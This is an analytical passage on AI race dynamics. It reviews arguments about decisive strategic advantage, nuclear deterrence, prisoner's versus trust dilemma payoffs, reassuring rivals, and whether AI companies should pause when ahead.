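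Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question the assumption that a country could dominate its rivals by reaching some level of AI first. They imagine AI advancing through numbered levels of capability. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but it doesn't follow that it could dominate one at level 29. There may be no level at which being one step ahead is enough. If so, reaching a level first is the wrong goal, because a country would also have to stay far ahead.

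Theft makes it harder for one developer to get far ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which only the top level would stop a determined attack by a well-resourced state. They put AI companies at level 2 or 3 in 2025. Katzke and Futerman add that good security creates its own danger. If China can steal American research, the United States won't get far ahead, but preventing that theft would give China more reason to attack.

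Today's main rivals already have nuclear weapons, unlike the Soviet Union during the American nuclear monopoly. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, explain that a country with a decisive advantage would have to reduce the expected damage from nuclear retaliation to a level it could accept. If a rival had 200 warheads and an attacker could destroy or intercept each one with 99% reliability, two would still get through on average, and the chance of stopping them all would be only 13%. A 90% chance of stopping all 200 would require about 99.95% reliability for each warhead.

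This calculation assumes that each warhead survives or fails independently. A single breakthrough could make many fail together, for instance by revealing every submarine at once or disabling the system that sends launch orders. Hendrycks and colleagues include such breakthroughs among their possible "superweapons". But the attacker couldn't test its method against the real arsenal beforehand, and it could lose several cities if it made a mistake. The rival could also respond to the threat by building more warheads or preparing to launch them sooner, which would make an accidental war more likely.

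Nuclear weapons also don't protect against everything. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "subnuclear dominance" for an advantage, such as an overwhelming cyberweapon, that lets a state subdue its rivals while their nuclear deterrent still works. A country might hesitate to start a nuclear war over even a devastating cyberattack. So nuclear deterrence is a good reason to doubt that an AI lead would bring complete world domination, but a weaker reason to think a country that fell behind would be safe.

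### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

People who consider a race inevitable usually describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. Katzke and Futerman describe it as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. The table gives one state's payoffs in three versions of the game.

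| Version | Neither races | Only this state races | Only the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing view, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revision | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than an 11% chance that its rival will do the same. The threshold is that low because they value mutual restraint at 10. If they valued it at 3, the threshold would be 50%.

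Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy in their revised version. This is true only of strict dominance, because a state that races does as well as one that holds back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. Any doubt about the rival therefore still favours racing. Their argument depends on racing making the rival more likely to race, which the payoff table doesn't include. For example, if the rival has a 20% chance of racing when the state holds back and a 90% chance when it races, holding back is worth 2.4 and racing only 1.2.

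Root's RAND paper starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Both economies would grow fastest if the countries cooperated, but in equilibrium they sabotage each other. The incentives get worse when he adds wonder weapons, pre-emptive strikes or repeated rounds. The effect of repeated rounds is unexpected, because repetition often helps people cooperate by letting them punish a cheat in the next round. It may help less when a player could win so completely that there is no next round. Conditions for cooperation could appear once he adds shared dangers.

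Whether racing is rational therefore depends largely on which danger a government fears more. A government that worries mainly about a rival's victory is in something like a prisoner's dilemma, while one that worries as much about its own AI is in something like a trust dilemma. Sarah Kreps is more optimistic about racing, and argues in her contribution to Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that faster development could make relations between the great powers more stable.

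### Convincing a rival that it will survive

A leading country could also try to lower its rivals' estimate of p without slowing down. Patell and Guest consider how the United States might convince other countries that it wouldn't use advanced AI to destroy them. A rival doesn't have to believe this completely, because it is unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible and whether the United States would get one. If it puts those chances at 30% and 50%, and thinks there is a 40% chance that the United States would then use the advantage to destroy it, p is 6%. In the earlier example, that is enough to make covert sabotage worthwhile. If American reassurance lowers the 40% to 10%, p falls to 1.5% and sabotage is no longer worthwhile.

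The reassurance is hard to make believable. A promise that binds the United States today may not bind it once it is overwhelmingly powerful, and a later president may not share the intentions of the one who made it. Making a large sacrifice up front doesn't help much either, because an aggressive country has even more to gain than a peaceful one from preventing an attack while it builds its AI. Patell and Guest prefer that a country put up something it gets back if it keeps its word, such as valuable assets that a third party holds and the country forfeits if it attacks. But no realistic deposit is likely to be worth more than dominating the world.

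Patell and Guest also consider building AI that refuses to help destroy other countries. Rivals would have to verify that the AI refuses, that the United States has no secret AI that would help, and that the AI won't help design a more obedient successor. Ordinary research by the AI might also produce technology that people could turn into weapons. Patell and Guest don't think any one measure would be enough, but they think several together might be. This is especially so if rivals expect to catch up and need reassurance only until then.

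Patell and Guest offer this as an option to compare with the others, not as the best one. Its advantage is that partial success is useful, whereas a partly successful attempt to dominate could be the most dangerous outcome. Hendrycks and Khoja are more pessimistic and say states can't trust a rival not to use superintelligence against them.

### Companies that would pause if they were ahead

Most of these arguments are about governments, but companies build the AI. Rival governments may not care much about the difference between a company and its government. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's success at the board game Go as evidence of American state power. A company's bid for the lead could therefore provoke a foreign government even if the company had no military plans.

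Anthropic's 2026 scaling policy ties a pause in development to whether the company has a significant lead. A reasonable argument for this condition is that a company that stops while equally capable rivals continue may lose its influence without making the world much safer. But in the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, precautions are weakest when the race is close, which is also when the condition doesn't require a pause. If two companies each believe they are level, neither has to stop. Rivals have typically matched a leading model within twelve weeks, so whether the policy requires a pause depends heavily on what counts as a significant lead.

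A pause also shrinks the leader's advantage more when progress is fast. If the leader is three months ahead, a one-month pause cuts its advantage from 1.4-fold to 1.3-fold when ability doubles every six months, but from eightfold to fourfold when it doubles every month. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an earlier passage by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, which says that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage". A company that believes this will be especially reluctant to give up a month during an intelligence explosion, when it might most need the time to check that its AI is safe.

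In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called on AI companies to coordinate the pace of progress. If they slowed down together, each could take more care without falling behind the others. They would still need a way to check that nobody was secretly continuing, and American companies would need some assurance about Chinese ones.
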